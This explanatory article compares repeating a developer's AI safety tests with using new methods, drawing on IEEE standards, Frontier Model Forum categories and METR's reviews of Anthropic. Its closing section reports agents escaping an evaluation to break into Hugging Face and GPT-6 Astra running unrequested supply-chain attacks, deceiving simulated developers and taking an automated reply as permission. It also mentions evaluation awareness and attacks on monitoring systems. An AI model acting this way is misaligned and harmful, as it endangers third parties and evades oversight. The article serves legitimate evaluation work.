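# Independent AI Safety Evaluation: Repeating the Developer's Methods or Using Different Ones

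## What is an independent AI safety evaluator, and independent in what sense?

An independent AI safety evaluator is a person or organisation outside the company that builds an AI model (the developer). The evaluator tests the model for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, or assesses the developer's evidence for calling the model safe. Evaluators include nonprofits, government institutes and commercial firms. On 29 September 2026, executives of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House document promising to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, as NPR reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Evaluators told NPR that there is no standard yet for how they and developers work together.

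Suppose a developer tests a new model's ability to carry out AI research without human help and reports a score just below the level at which its own rules require stronger safeguards. An outside team gets ten days with the model. It can repeat the developer's test with the same tasks, prompts and scoring, or it can build a different test of the same ability. Repeating the test would reveal mistakes in how the developer ran it, but not a bad choice of tasks, because the same tasks would produce the same score again. A new test might reveal that problem, but if the model scored higher, the team would still have to work out whether the developer had underrated the model or the new tasks were easier.

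A team that takes no money from the developer could reasonably repeat the developer's methods or use different ones, so calling the team "independent" does not determine which it should do.

### What an evaluation measures, and what depends on it

In a safety evaluation, researchers give a model questions, tasks or scenarios and analyse the output. Some evaluations measure what a model can do, such as breaking into a computer network. Others look for unwanted behaviour, such as lying or taking on unassigned work. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a post by Britain's AI Security Institute from its first years as the AI Safety Institute, describes the techniques it used. The one that needed the fewest resources was a set of questions, with a second language model grading the answers against a rubric written by experts. In agent tasks, the model received software tools and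 had to complete a multi-step job, often finding a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. Domain experts also probed models by hand, which is called red teaming. Human uplift studies compared people who had an AI system's help with people who had only existing tools such as internet search.

The automated tests took one to two weeks, including reporting, while the most thorough expert work could take several. The institute therefore planned to start with the quicker tests and move to the longer ones where the first results raised concern. It acknowledged that a quick test can wrongly show low ability, in which case nobody would run the longer one.

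A score also depends on elicitation, the testers' effort to draw out the strongest performance or worst behaviour a model can produce. Testers can reword prompts, adjust settings, train the model further on similar tasks, break its safeguards, or give it software for searching the internet and managing files. When it wrote the post, the AI Security Institute thought it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to draw out as much as a determined attacker might. A result below the threshold therefore means that one team's efforts did not push the model past it.

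The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members are AI developers, describes a safety framework as a process in two stages. First, a capability assessment shows whether the model has crossed a threshold, such as being able to substantially help someone make a biological weapon. If it has, the developer adds safeguards, and a second assessment tests whether they reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The developer then decides whether to release the model or continue training it. A model that scores below the threshold need not enter the second stage, so if its score is wrongly low, nobody may test whether the safeguards against that danger would work.

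Evaluators themselves say that passing a test is only limited evidence of safety. The institute called the science too young for certification, meaning a confident assurance that a system is safe. Two years later, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is still very hard to make results informative about settings other than those tested. Evaluators also worry about evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, because it may change how the model behaves. Mallen still thought some findings were very meaningful, such as evidence that current systems do not game their tasks in pursuit of a long-term goal.

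### Who does the evaluating

Among the nonprofits, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) focuses on what models can do on their own, especially in AI research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports METR's recent tests of publicly available models, and its full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. SecureBio tests biological capabilities.

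Governments run their own evaluation teams. The UK AI Security Institute has concentrated on chemical, biological and cyber misuse, effects on society, autonomous action and the strength of safeguards. It argues that state evaluators can draw on national security information. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Both countries belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of nine countries and the European Union that works on shared approaches to measuring advanced AI.

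Commercial firms have entered the field more recently. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose staff were to work inside Anthropic as embedded evaluators, with access close to an employee's. Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to other companies. NPR found that the two firms' press releases did not address the possible conflict of interest.

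### Two kinds of independence

The Accenture case raises a question about organisational independence, meaning freedom from the developer's money, management and control over publication. Anthropic means this kind of independence when it asks, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that evaluators hold no equity in the company they assess and not depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator has methodological independence when it chooses its own questions, tasks, tools and scoring instead of using the developer's.

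An evaluator can be organisationally independent of a developer but have little methodological independence. In its Risk Report of February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very low catastrophic risk from its model Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed that argument and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of problems with analytical rigour. A reviewer controlled by Anthropic would be unlikely to have published that finding. But METR was examining Anthropic's own claim and argument, although it added some estimates of its own. The non-public material, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, included evidence from an earlier review: five passages redacted from a public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two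 dozen questions. If Anthropic had overlooked a danger altogether, such material might not have revealed it.

The reverse case is a team of the developer's own employees who took no part in the original assessment and test the model with their own methods. The Frontier Model Forum accepts "sufficiently independent" insiders as a possible source of open-ended testing. Such a team can have a wide choice of methods but no organisational independence, since the developer pays its members, directs them and decides what they may publish. They may well find a failure that the first team missed, but people outside the company might not hear of it.

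Most real arrangements fall between these two. METR has accepted no funding from AI companies, but it makes heavy use of free access to their models. It has disclosed that free computing and its work with unreleased models encourage "a cordial relationship with AI companies", NPR reports. Control over publication also varies. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. SecureBio has less freedom at Anthropic. It conducts narrow reviews and needs the company's permission to publish the results, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

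A developer's control over an evaluator's time can also limit the evaluator's choice of methods. Even if the developer allows any method, giving the evaluator only four days rules out most of them. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to evaluate it. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and in the end received four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, gives 20 business days or more as the time often necessary. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another nonprofit evaluator, told NPR that 10 to 14 days' notice before a release is common.

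### How software engineers define independence

Software engineers worked on this problem long before AI evaluators did. Verification and validation is their name for checking that a system meets its written requirements and serves its intended use. The engineering association IEEE (2005) defines independent verification and validation by three parameters in an annex to the 2004 edition of its standard 1012. The annex offers guidance and imposes no requirements. The current edition of the standard dates from 2024.

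Technical independence means that the checking team took no part in development and forms its own understanding of the problem and of how the system solves it. IEEE's reason is that a fresh viewpoint helps to detect subtle errors overlooked by people too close to the solution. Managerial independence means that a separate organisation is responsible for the checking. It chooses which parts of the system to examine and which techniques to use, sets the schedule, and reports its findings without needing the developers' approval. Financial independence means that the developers do not control the budget, so they cannot stop an awkward analysis by diverting its funding.

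IEEE places the choice of techniques under managerial independence and the choice of tools under technical independence, so methodological independence, as defined above, includes parts of both. An AI evaluator may use its own staff and software and still lack managerial independence because the developer has decided which risks the evaluator may examine.

Under the annex, a technically independent team "uses or develops its own set of test and analysis tools", separate from the developer's. IEEE permits the team to share support software, such as compilers, assemblers and utilities, with the developer. It also permits sharing simulations of the system where an independent version would cost too much. The checking team must run qualification tests on any shared tool to make sure it contains no errors that could mask errors in the software being checked. Off-the-shelf tools with a long history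 of use are exempt from those tests, and for them IEEE considers it most important to verify the input data.

The rule applies fairly well to AI. The closest equivalent to a shared tool is the harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control software through which a model carries out a test task. If a fault in the harness cuts off the model's attempts too early, two teams that use it will both record a low score. An evaluator could look for such a fault by first running the harness on tasks whose outcome it already knows. Shared software is common in this field. For example, the UK institute wrote its testing framework, Inspect, partly for other evaluators to use. Little of this software is old enough to qualify for the exemption for long-established tools.

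IEEE also describes five common arrangements and rates each on the three parameters:

| Arrangement | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical: a separate organisation does the checking | rigorous | rigorous | rigorous |
| Modified: the checkers report to the lead contractor, on a separate budget | rigorous | conditional | rigorous |
| Integrated: a separate organisation works side by side with the developers | conditional | rigorous | rigorous |
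| Internal: the developer's own staff, preferably not those who built the system | conditional | conditional | conditional |
| Embedded: the developer's own staff check that developers follow procedure | minimal | minimal | minimal |

In the modified and integrated arrangements, too, one kind of independence can weaken while another stays intact. The integrated arrangement most resembles what AI companies now call embedded evaluation, in which outsiders work at the developer's premises, although IEEE reserves the word "embedded" for the developer's own employees. IEEE's rating of internal teams also casts some doubt on whether the insiders the Forum calls independent really are. IEEE warns that an internal team may overlook an error because it shares the assumptions or development environment that hid the error from the developers.

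NASA's experience gives some support to the preference for separate people and tools. The agency reports that engineers found problems in the software of the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station well into operations, although its best people had worked on both, and that new tools and perspectives revealed further serious issues. However, NASA runs an independent verification programme and so has reason to value it.

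### What the outside work is for

The Frontier Model Forum sorts outside assessments into three types by purpose. In confirmation, the evaluator checks the developer's own assessment. It may re-run a test (replication), review whether the test's design measures what it claims to measure, or review the reasoning that leads from the results to the conclusion that the model is safe. In robustness assessment, the evaluator examines the same safety claims using different methods, which it develops and chooses itself. This includes adversarial testing, where testers try to break the safeguards as an attacker would. In supplementation, outsiders provide expertise or staff that the developer lacks, such as biosecurity specialists who design a test for internal use. This work is useful, but it is not an independent check, and a specialist who designed the developer's test is badly placed to judge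 it afterwards.

The Forum discusses a case almost identical to the model just below the threshold, and says that replicating the specific tests becomes helpful there. Elsewhere it suggests that models approaching a threshold might benefit from robustness assessment as well as confirmation, so it does not really choose between the two. It presents the scheme as a description of what its members do or have considered, not as a standard, and it leaves the developer to decide when to bring in outsiders and for what purpose. This is to be expected from the developers' own association, but the categories are still usable.

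In a post on the forum LessWrong, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research instead divides the field into fact generation and evidence analysis. Evaluators generate facts when they test a model for dangerous capabilities or try to break into a company's systems. They analyse evidence when they use facts, whoever produced them, to judge risk. His examples of fact generation include capability tests by METR and the UK institute, Apollo's tests for scheming and CAISI's evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. He classes METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk as evidence analysis.

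Shlegeris thinks the two activities call for different skills, and he doubts that any one organisation should do both. His table does include a project that combined them, METR's Frontier Risk Report, so the combination is at least workable. He also suspects that, in the period when AI is most dangerous, outsiders should produce only a small part of the relevant facts and the company should report the rest. This is contestable, because an analyst who works from the company's facts can show that a conclusion does not follow from them but is much less likely to notice that a fact is wrong or missing.

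His distinction differs from the Forum's. The Forum counts both replication and review of the developer's reasoning as confirmation, but only replication, which uses the developer's methods, generates new facts.

### A scale of four steps

A useful way to compare evaluations is by how much the developer has decided about the work before the evaluator begins. By this measure, they fall roughly into four levels.

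1. Review the developer's evidence. The developer has fixed the question, the tests and the results, and the evaluator judges whether they support the conclusion. In October 2025, for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the evaluator read drafts of Anthropic's report with and without redactions, and then obtained further non-public evidence in writing and in conversation.

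2. Re-run the developer's tests. The question and the method stay the same and the evaluator produces the results afresh. According to the Frontier Model Forum, evaluators may repeat a whole suite with identical prompts and scoring when the risks are high. More often they repeat only those results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold.

3. Test the same claim with new methods. The developer's claim still sets the question, and the evaluator chooses how to test it. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems with which Anthropic monitors its own AI agents, and discovered several vulnerabilities that were new. A developer that relies on its monitoring is claiming, in effect, that the monitoring works, and here an outsider tried to prove otherwise.

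4. Choose the question oneself. The evaluator decides which danger to investigate, whether or not a developer has made any claim about it. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several developers gave access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed the companies instead of single models, and designed the exercise to recur periodically, without waiting for a public release.

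The choice in the opening example is between the second and third steps. The scale measures only methodological independence, so METR's Frontier Risk Report is at the top even though the participating companies had to approve what non-public information METR disclosed. A project can also occupy several steps at once, as this one did when METR combined its own tests with information from the companies and the system cards that developers publish alongside new models.

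The lower steps require the developer to have made a definite claim. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks that, on the risk of losing control of AI, companies do not make structured, standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Where she is right, an evaluator who wants to re-run a test or re-examine a claim must first work out what the claim is, with or without the developer.

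## What does repeating or reviewing the developer's own tests establish?

Suppose the developer in the opening example reported a score of 48% on its test of AI research, and its rules require stronger safeguards at 50%. The score justifies going ahead only if the developer ran the test properly, the test measures the ability that the rules are about, and 48% is good enough evidence that the stronger safeguards can wait. Each of the Frontier Model Forum's three forms of confirmation addresses one of these conditions. Replication checks the run, methodology review checks the design of the test, and what the Forum calls holistic review checks the reasoning from the result to the decision. An evaluator who does only one of these has to trust the developer on the other two conditions.

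### Running the test again

To replicate a test, an evaluator needs a model almost identical to the one the developer tested and a full record of the procedure, from the exact prompts to the scoring rubric. The Forum admits that these are often difficult to get. A technique may be a trade secret, or the developer may have no secure way to share the infrastructure. The evaluator also needs people who understand how such models work and specialists in the danger being tested, such as cybersecurity experts for a test of hacking.

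Replication catches mistakes in execution. An evaluator who follows the written procedure may find that the developer's own run departed from it, that a small change in a prompt moves the score much more than the developer realised, or that the scoring method favours some answers for no good reason. Scores also depend on settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. The Forum says replication often reveals problems like these, but it gives no actual case.

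Because models do not give the same answers every time, a second run will rarely produce exactly the same score as the first. This matters most when the score is close to a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 50 out of 100 tasks and the model has a 48% chance of solving each one. The standard deviation of the total is about five tasks, and more than a third of all runs will reach 50 or more. If the developer reported a score below 50 and an evaluator gets 51 on a single run, that does not show that the developer made an error. Running the whole test 25 times would reduce the standard deviation of the average to about one point, at 25 times the cost, but the evaluator would only know more precisely how the model does on those 100 tasks.

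### Reviewing the design

A reviewer can assess a test's design by reading it instead of running it. The reviewer needs the specifications, the scoring rubrics, the statistical methods and the developer's reasons for thinking that the tasks represent the danger. The main concern is construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. For example, questions about pathogens may test general knowledge of microbiology but reveal little about the ability to make a weapon, and a "capture the flag" exercise may test puzzle-solving more than real hacking.

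A test's coverage and difficulty also affect what repeating it can establish. The Forum mentions tests that ask for facts but never for a plan with several steps, and tests that assume all users have the same level of skill. A test so easy that every model passes can't distinguish dangerous models from the rest, while a very hard test can miss a danger that requires less skill than the test does.

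The Forum thinks these reviews are most valuable early, while the developer can still change the design, but acknowledges that they cannot catch errors that arise only when the test runs. In the opening example, a design reviewer could object to the choice of tasks, which a replication would reuse, but might never learn that a faulty harness had cut half the attempts short.

OpenAI chose this kind of review in 2025 for gpt-oss, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and train further. The company wanted to know whether a malicious person could train it to reach what OpenAI's safety framework calls "High" capability in biology or cyber operations. To estimate the worst case, OpenAI did the harmful training itself, a technique called adversarial fine-tuning. It asked outside assessors to review its methods and results and recommend changes. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem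 with external testing* (2025) explains that the company did not ask them to repeat the work because few organisations outside the largest AI companies have the necessary infrastructure and expertise.

The review took several weeks. OpenAI shared details of its fine-tuning method and records of the model's attempts at the test tasks, and the assessors returned structured recommendations, some of which led OpenAI to change the final fine-tuning process. The company reported which recommendations it had adopted, and why it had declined the others, in its technical paper and the model's system card.

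OpenAI's argument for review over repetition is fair. A team with much less computing power would probably have produced a weaker version of the harmful model, and a low score from that version would have been falsely reassuring. But because the assessors reviewed the tests rather than repeating them, they had no worst-case result of their own. They could say that the fine-tuning should have been stronger, and the records of attempts gave them some view of how the tests had run. They had to rely on what OpenAI showed them to judge whether it had carried out the improved training competently.

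### Reviewing the reasoning

Developers usually explain in a written argument how their test results support a decision. A developer might claim, for instance, that its model cannot meaningfully help anyone make a biological weapon, then set out the test results and assumptions behind the claim and the conditions under which it holds. The reviewer checks each inference in turn. The Forum lists some common faults, such as treating a lack of evidence for a danger as evidence that there is no danger, citing the favourable results and dismissing the rest, and overestimating how hard it will be for attackers to get round a safeguard.

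A review can raise objections that repeating the developer's work would not resolve, as METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about the use of its model, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR objected to the survey's sample size, its framing and how finely its questions distinguished between answers, and its own earlier research had found that people give poorly calibrated answers to similar surveys. It also thought the overall argument overlooked the chance that AI would substantially speed up research before fully automating it.

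The reviewer of an argument works mainly from documents, which describe how a safeguard should work. It may not work that way under attack. Reviewers also differ in what they consider a serious gap, and their verdict applies only to the version they reviewed. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report on Claude Opus 4.6, it assessed the version of 11 February and then another that it received on 3 March. It expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the later version, and committed to publishing an updated review if any further changes materially affected its opinion.

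A reviewer can rely less on the developer's documents by using its own evidence. In the February review, METR also drew on its own measurement of Opus 4.6's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that a model can complete at a given success rate. METR had not collected this evidence for the review, but it gave the reviewers an impression of the model's abilities that did not come from Anthropic.

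### Why use the developer's methods at all?

The strongest reason to repeat the developer's own tests is that the results are comparable. If two teams use the same tasks, prompts and scoring but get different scores, the difference must come from something about the runs, such as the model version, the settings, a mistake or chance. If they use different tests, a gap may only reflect a difference in difficulty. A developer therefore has less room to dismiss an unwelcome result from its own test, since it can hardly object to the choice of test, though it can still say that the evaluator ran it badly.

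Repeating the developer's method also checks the claim the decision depended on. If a company released a model because it scored 48%, somebody ought to check whether that score was right. A better test of the same ability might tell us more about the model without showing whether the original score was correct.

Reusing a finished test also saves work, because the evaluator does not have to write tasks, recruit experts to grade them or establish how well people do on them. A team with only four days, such as SecureBio with GPT-6 Astra, might not be able to produce a result otherwise.

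However, using the developer's method protects a finding only from the developer's objections. Other people can still reject the method, which is roughly what happened when METR measured the speed of progress at Anthropic.

### Measuring Anthropic with Anthropic's index

In the longer of two documents it published on 5 November 2026, METR tried to establish whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration was due to AI helping with the research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews.

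METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research organisation Epoch AI created the original, which combines a model's results on many tests into a single number. The method, item response theory, comes from the design of examinations. In a common form of it, a model of capability *C* taking a test of difficulty *D* has an expected score of

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

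where *a* expresses how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of the test should score 50%. A computer program adjusts all the values of *C*, *D* and *a* together until the predicted scores fit the real ones as closely as possible. Not every model has to take every test, so researchers can place an old model and a new one on the same scale even if they have few tests in common.

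*Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an unofficial summary of one of Anthropic's system cards, reports that the company's version of the index covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests. Most of the tests are internal. Anthropic has combined its results with Epoch's public data, but the two sets overlap little, so outsiders cannot calculate Anthropic's index from public scores.

The acceleration is the slope of the index for Anthropic's best models after October 2025 divided by the slope before. For example, if the index had risen by 10 points a year before that date and 19 points a year afterwards, the acceleration would be 1.9. METR estimated an acceleration of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which means that Anthropic made about two years of progress, at the old rate, in one year. The ratio doesn't depend on the index's zero point or unit, but it would change if the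 upper part of the scale were stretched, so the result assumes that a point near the top represents as much progress as a point lower down.

Anthropic reported an acceleration of about 1.7 in the system card of its model Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* identifies three recent ones by the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training finished between July and October. Both parties used the same index, so they did not need to argue about whose test was harder. The gap is also small compared with the uncertainty, since 1.7 is well inside METR's interval.

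Adding the internal models changed the interpretation more than the number. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi concedes that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. He thinks the internal models rule this out. Outsiders could not have tested that explanation without Anthropic's data.

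This was not replication in the Forum's sense, because METR analysed scores that Anthropic had produced. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models or to Anthropic's internal systems. METR did receive sample tasks and answers, but any mistake Anthropic made in running its tests would probably carry over into METR's figure of 1.9. Two Anthropic researchers also met METR's staff often, collected data for them, did some of the analysis and commented on the work. They were probably the people best able to explain the figures and the most used to Anthropic's way of reading them.

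### What else METR relied on, and how firm the figure is

METR could not tell from the index alone why it was rising, so it looked at other internal data. It received figures on training compute (the processing power used to train models), staff numbers, training efficiency, the amount of code written and spending on AI agents. METR became confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

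In informal polls on the company's internal Slack, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, about double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered this very weak evidence, Infobae reports, because people had put little effort into their answers and because faster individuals do not make the whole company faster by the same factor. METR had criticised Anthropic's survey in February on similar grounds.

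METR also redid the calculation with other statistical methods, other selections of tests and some models left out. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, says that almost every version still gave a result of around two. But the full range was 1.1 to 2.9, and 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. According to Rodriguez, METR suggested that Anthropic might have been catching up with its competitors, or that its models might have been less tuned to the tests than theirs. She adds that the economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced.

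Such choices matter in any estimate of this kind. To study whether AI progress has accelerated, Epoch AI selected and arranged the data in four ways and fitted eight curves to each, starting with a straight line, which allows for no acceleration. It notes that under one common arrangement, releasing models more often looks like faster progress even if it is not. Epoch had to try all four ways to learn that its broad conclusions were the same for each.

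Toby Ord, a philosopher, objects more specifically that Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and larger runs usually bring a one-off gain. He calculates that the acceleration is only about 1.4 after allowing for that gain. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had raised a similar possibility about Mythos Preview. It also suggested that Anthropic might tune its models more heavily to its internal tests than to public ones, which would inflate its index. METR's finding about compute weakens Ord's objection but does not refute it, because one very large run can raise the later part of the line even if compute has grown at its usual rate on average. Buck Shlegeris replies that Anthropic redacted METR's main reasons for its conclusion and left only the test scores.

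Ord's 1.4 and the 1.4 for all developers are both just outside METR's confidence interval. This is possible because the interval covers only the statistical error in one method of calculation, not the doubt about whether that method is right. METR allows for a wider range in its overall judgement and would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions internal disagreement at METR, and most but not all of the project's staff share the conclusion.

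METR says its estimate could be too high because the index concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check, or because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. The estimate could also be too low if some growth rates are still rising, or if the index understates the effect of new models on real work, as it sometimes has before. METR found no bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next twelve months, but it had changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as new information arrived, and it was not confident in this finding.

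The first of these reservations arises because METR used Anthropic's index. An evaluator that wanted to know about long, untidy research projects would have had to build its own measure, and could then have said much less about whether Anthropic's 1.7 was right. Using Anthropic's index gave METR a result that Anthropic found hard to reject. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His agreement is some evidence that METR interpreted the data sensibly, but not that the index measures the right thing, since he and METR were looking at the same index.

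### Accepting the conclusion and disputing a step

The other document of 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), assessed an argument in the risk report Anthropic had published in August 2026. METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

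Rodriguez describes the threshold as the point at which AI speeds up Anthropic's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, the company planned to have taken specific steps to protect its models from theft and to monitor AI development inside the company. In the public report, it acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that the company did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast.

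METR had also received a private version, which was less definite. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two overall. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the private figures for one leading indicator. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

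METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about the danger and did not claim that the company had measured badly. It disputed the use of an estimate of 1.97, which carried considerable uncertainty, to state publicly that the models had not reached the threshold of 2. METR's own estimate three months later had an interval more than one unit wide. If Anthropic's estimate was even roughly as uncertain, a difference of 0.03 could not show which side of the threshold the models were on.

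One can consistently think that the risk was low and that the models may have crossed the threshold, because an early-warning threshold is supposed to come before the danger becomes serious. Whether the models had crossed it still mattered, because crossing it calls for extra precautions. A reviewer asked only whether the models were safe could have said yes without mentioning that they may have crossed the threshold.

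METR could not have found this by reading the public report, which did not show how close the estimate was to two. Repeating the measurement would not have been enough either, since a second result of 1.97 would also have been below two. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since stated, in a filing for its stock-market listing, that it has crossed the threshold, based on its current pace and what it expects from its next models. This fits METR's suspicion but does not confirm it, because the filing is about the company's position in the autumn and METR's doubt was about the July models.

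### A faithful re-run of a faulty test

Anthropic's index combines hundreds of tests, so a few bad ones may have little effect on the result, but many bad tasks within a single test are a more serious problem. SWE-bench Pro is a set of programming tasks that developers use to compare their models' software engineering ability. A model receives existing code and a description of the change to make, and automated checks test whether its solution works. OpenAI audited the set in July 2026 and estimated that about 30% of the public tasks are broken.

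The effect on a score depends on how the tasks are broken. If the faulty 30% rejected every correct solution, a flawless programmer would score 70%, and no model could cross a developer's danger threshold of 75%. If they accepted any solution at all, a model unable to solve a single sound task would score 30%. An evaluator who re-ran the set under identical conditions would get the same wrong score, and people who saw only the match would probably trust it more than before.

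A design review is much more likely to find the fault, as long as the reviewers examine individual tasks and not just the description of the set. If 30% of tasks are broken, a random sample of ten will contain at least one broken task about 97% of the time. Recognising a broken task takes longer, because an expert has to work through the problem and decide whether a rejected solution was correct. An evaluator who replicates the test can also find the fault by reading the model's failed attempts as well as comparing the totals.

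Reviewers have to examine many more tasks to correct the score than to cast doubt on it. If three tasks in a sample of ten are broken, the share of broken tasks in the whole set could be anywhere from about 7% to about 65%, which is too wide a range to determine what the model should have scored.

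## What can an evaluator's own methods find that the developer's tests miss?

An evaluator that writes its own tasks avoids the faults in the developer's tasks and can test for things the developer didn't. Suppose the test on which the model in the opening example scored 48% contains only research problems that take an hour or two. If the model becomes dangerous on projects that last a week, neither re-running that test nor repairing its faulty tasks will reveal the danger.

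An evaluator with a different threat model (an idea of who or what might cause harm, and how) looks for failures that the developer did not have in mind. New tasks put the model in new situations, and stronger elicitation can reveal abilities that weaker attempts missed. The Frontier Model Forum says that outsiders can also bring measurement methods from cybersecurity or from the safety engineering of other technologies, and may find failures that standard AI tests do not look for. The developer also cannot have trained its model, on purpose or by accident, on a test it has never seen.

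### An attack nobody asked for

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from one of the company's cybersecurity evaluations and broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. The UK AI Security Institute drew on earlier incidents when it tested OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, before its release in September. The institute tested in a simulated environment whether the model would attack systems outside its assignment.

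Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on, in 29.2% of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. The attacks included deceiving simulated software developers. On its website, the institute (AISI) states only that Astra does this more often in simulations than previous OpenAI models.

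The institute had switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block such activity. The 29.2% therefore reflects what the model tends to do without them. OpenAI's standard safeguards are meant to prevent this activity in ordinary use.

A sceptic could also say that the model had misunderstood its instructions. AISI had good reason to take this seriously, because one of its own tests had gone wrong in July. It was comparing an existing cyber range, a simulated network for agents to attack, with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. It gave the agents live internet access, and some of them acted against real systems outside the range. According to OpenAI, AISI had not told the agents explicitly how they could and could not use the internet, which may have contributed. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found the behaviour "entirely unsurprising" in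 agents with open internet access and no classifiers.

In the Astra test, the institute checked whether unclear wording was the explanation by explicitly limiting the assignment to a list of local systems. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets. Unclear wording cannot account for those runs, but it may account for a good part of the 29.2% if "occasionally" means much less than that.

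Astra also often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. It is unclear whether a model that asks first and then attacks anyway is more careful than one that never asks. The institute's main reservation was that Astra may have behaved differently after spotting signs of a simulation. It concluded from the transcripts and earlier incidents only that Astra could possibly attempt the same kind of attack outside a simulation.

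OpenAI's own tests had suggested the opposite. In its safety overview of Astra, OpenAI says the model is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by a software security company, gives figures from one of OpenAI's simulations. Across 54,218 tasks, OpenAI flagged Astra 34 times for behaviour at severity level three or higher, and Sol 73 times. However, Astra searched for credentials, such as passwords, more often than Sol did.

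The newer model was about half as likely as the older one to misbehave seriously in OpenAI's test, but more than four times as likely to complete an attack in the institute's. Both results can be right, because a model can behave better on average but worse in one dangerous situation. If one in 10,000 of OpenAI's tasks, or about five in total, had offered the same temptation as the institute's test, then at the institute's rates Astra would have completed an attack in one or two of them and Sol probably in none. That difference would go unnoticed in totals of 34 and 73 flags. The institute found the problem because it created the dangerous situation on purpose.

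The institute knew which situation to create because something similar had already happened. It thinks expanding its methods could reveal many more related failures, but it calls spotting failures that no earlier model has shown an "urgent and open technical question". On 9 September, OpenAI also added a caveat to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), saying that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

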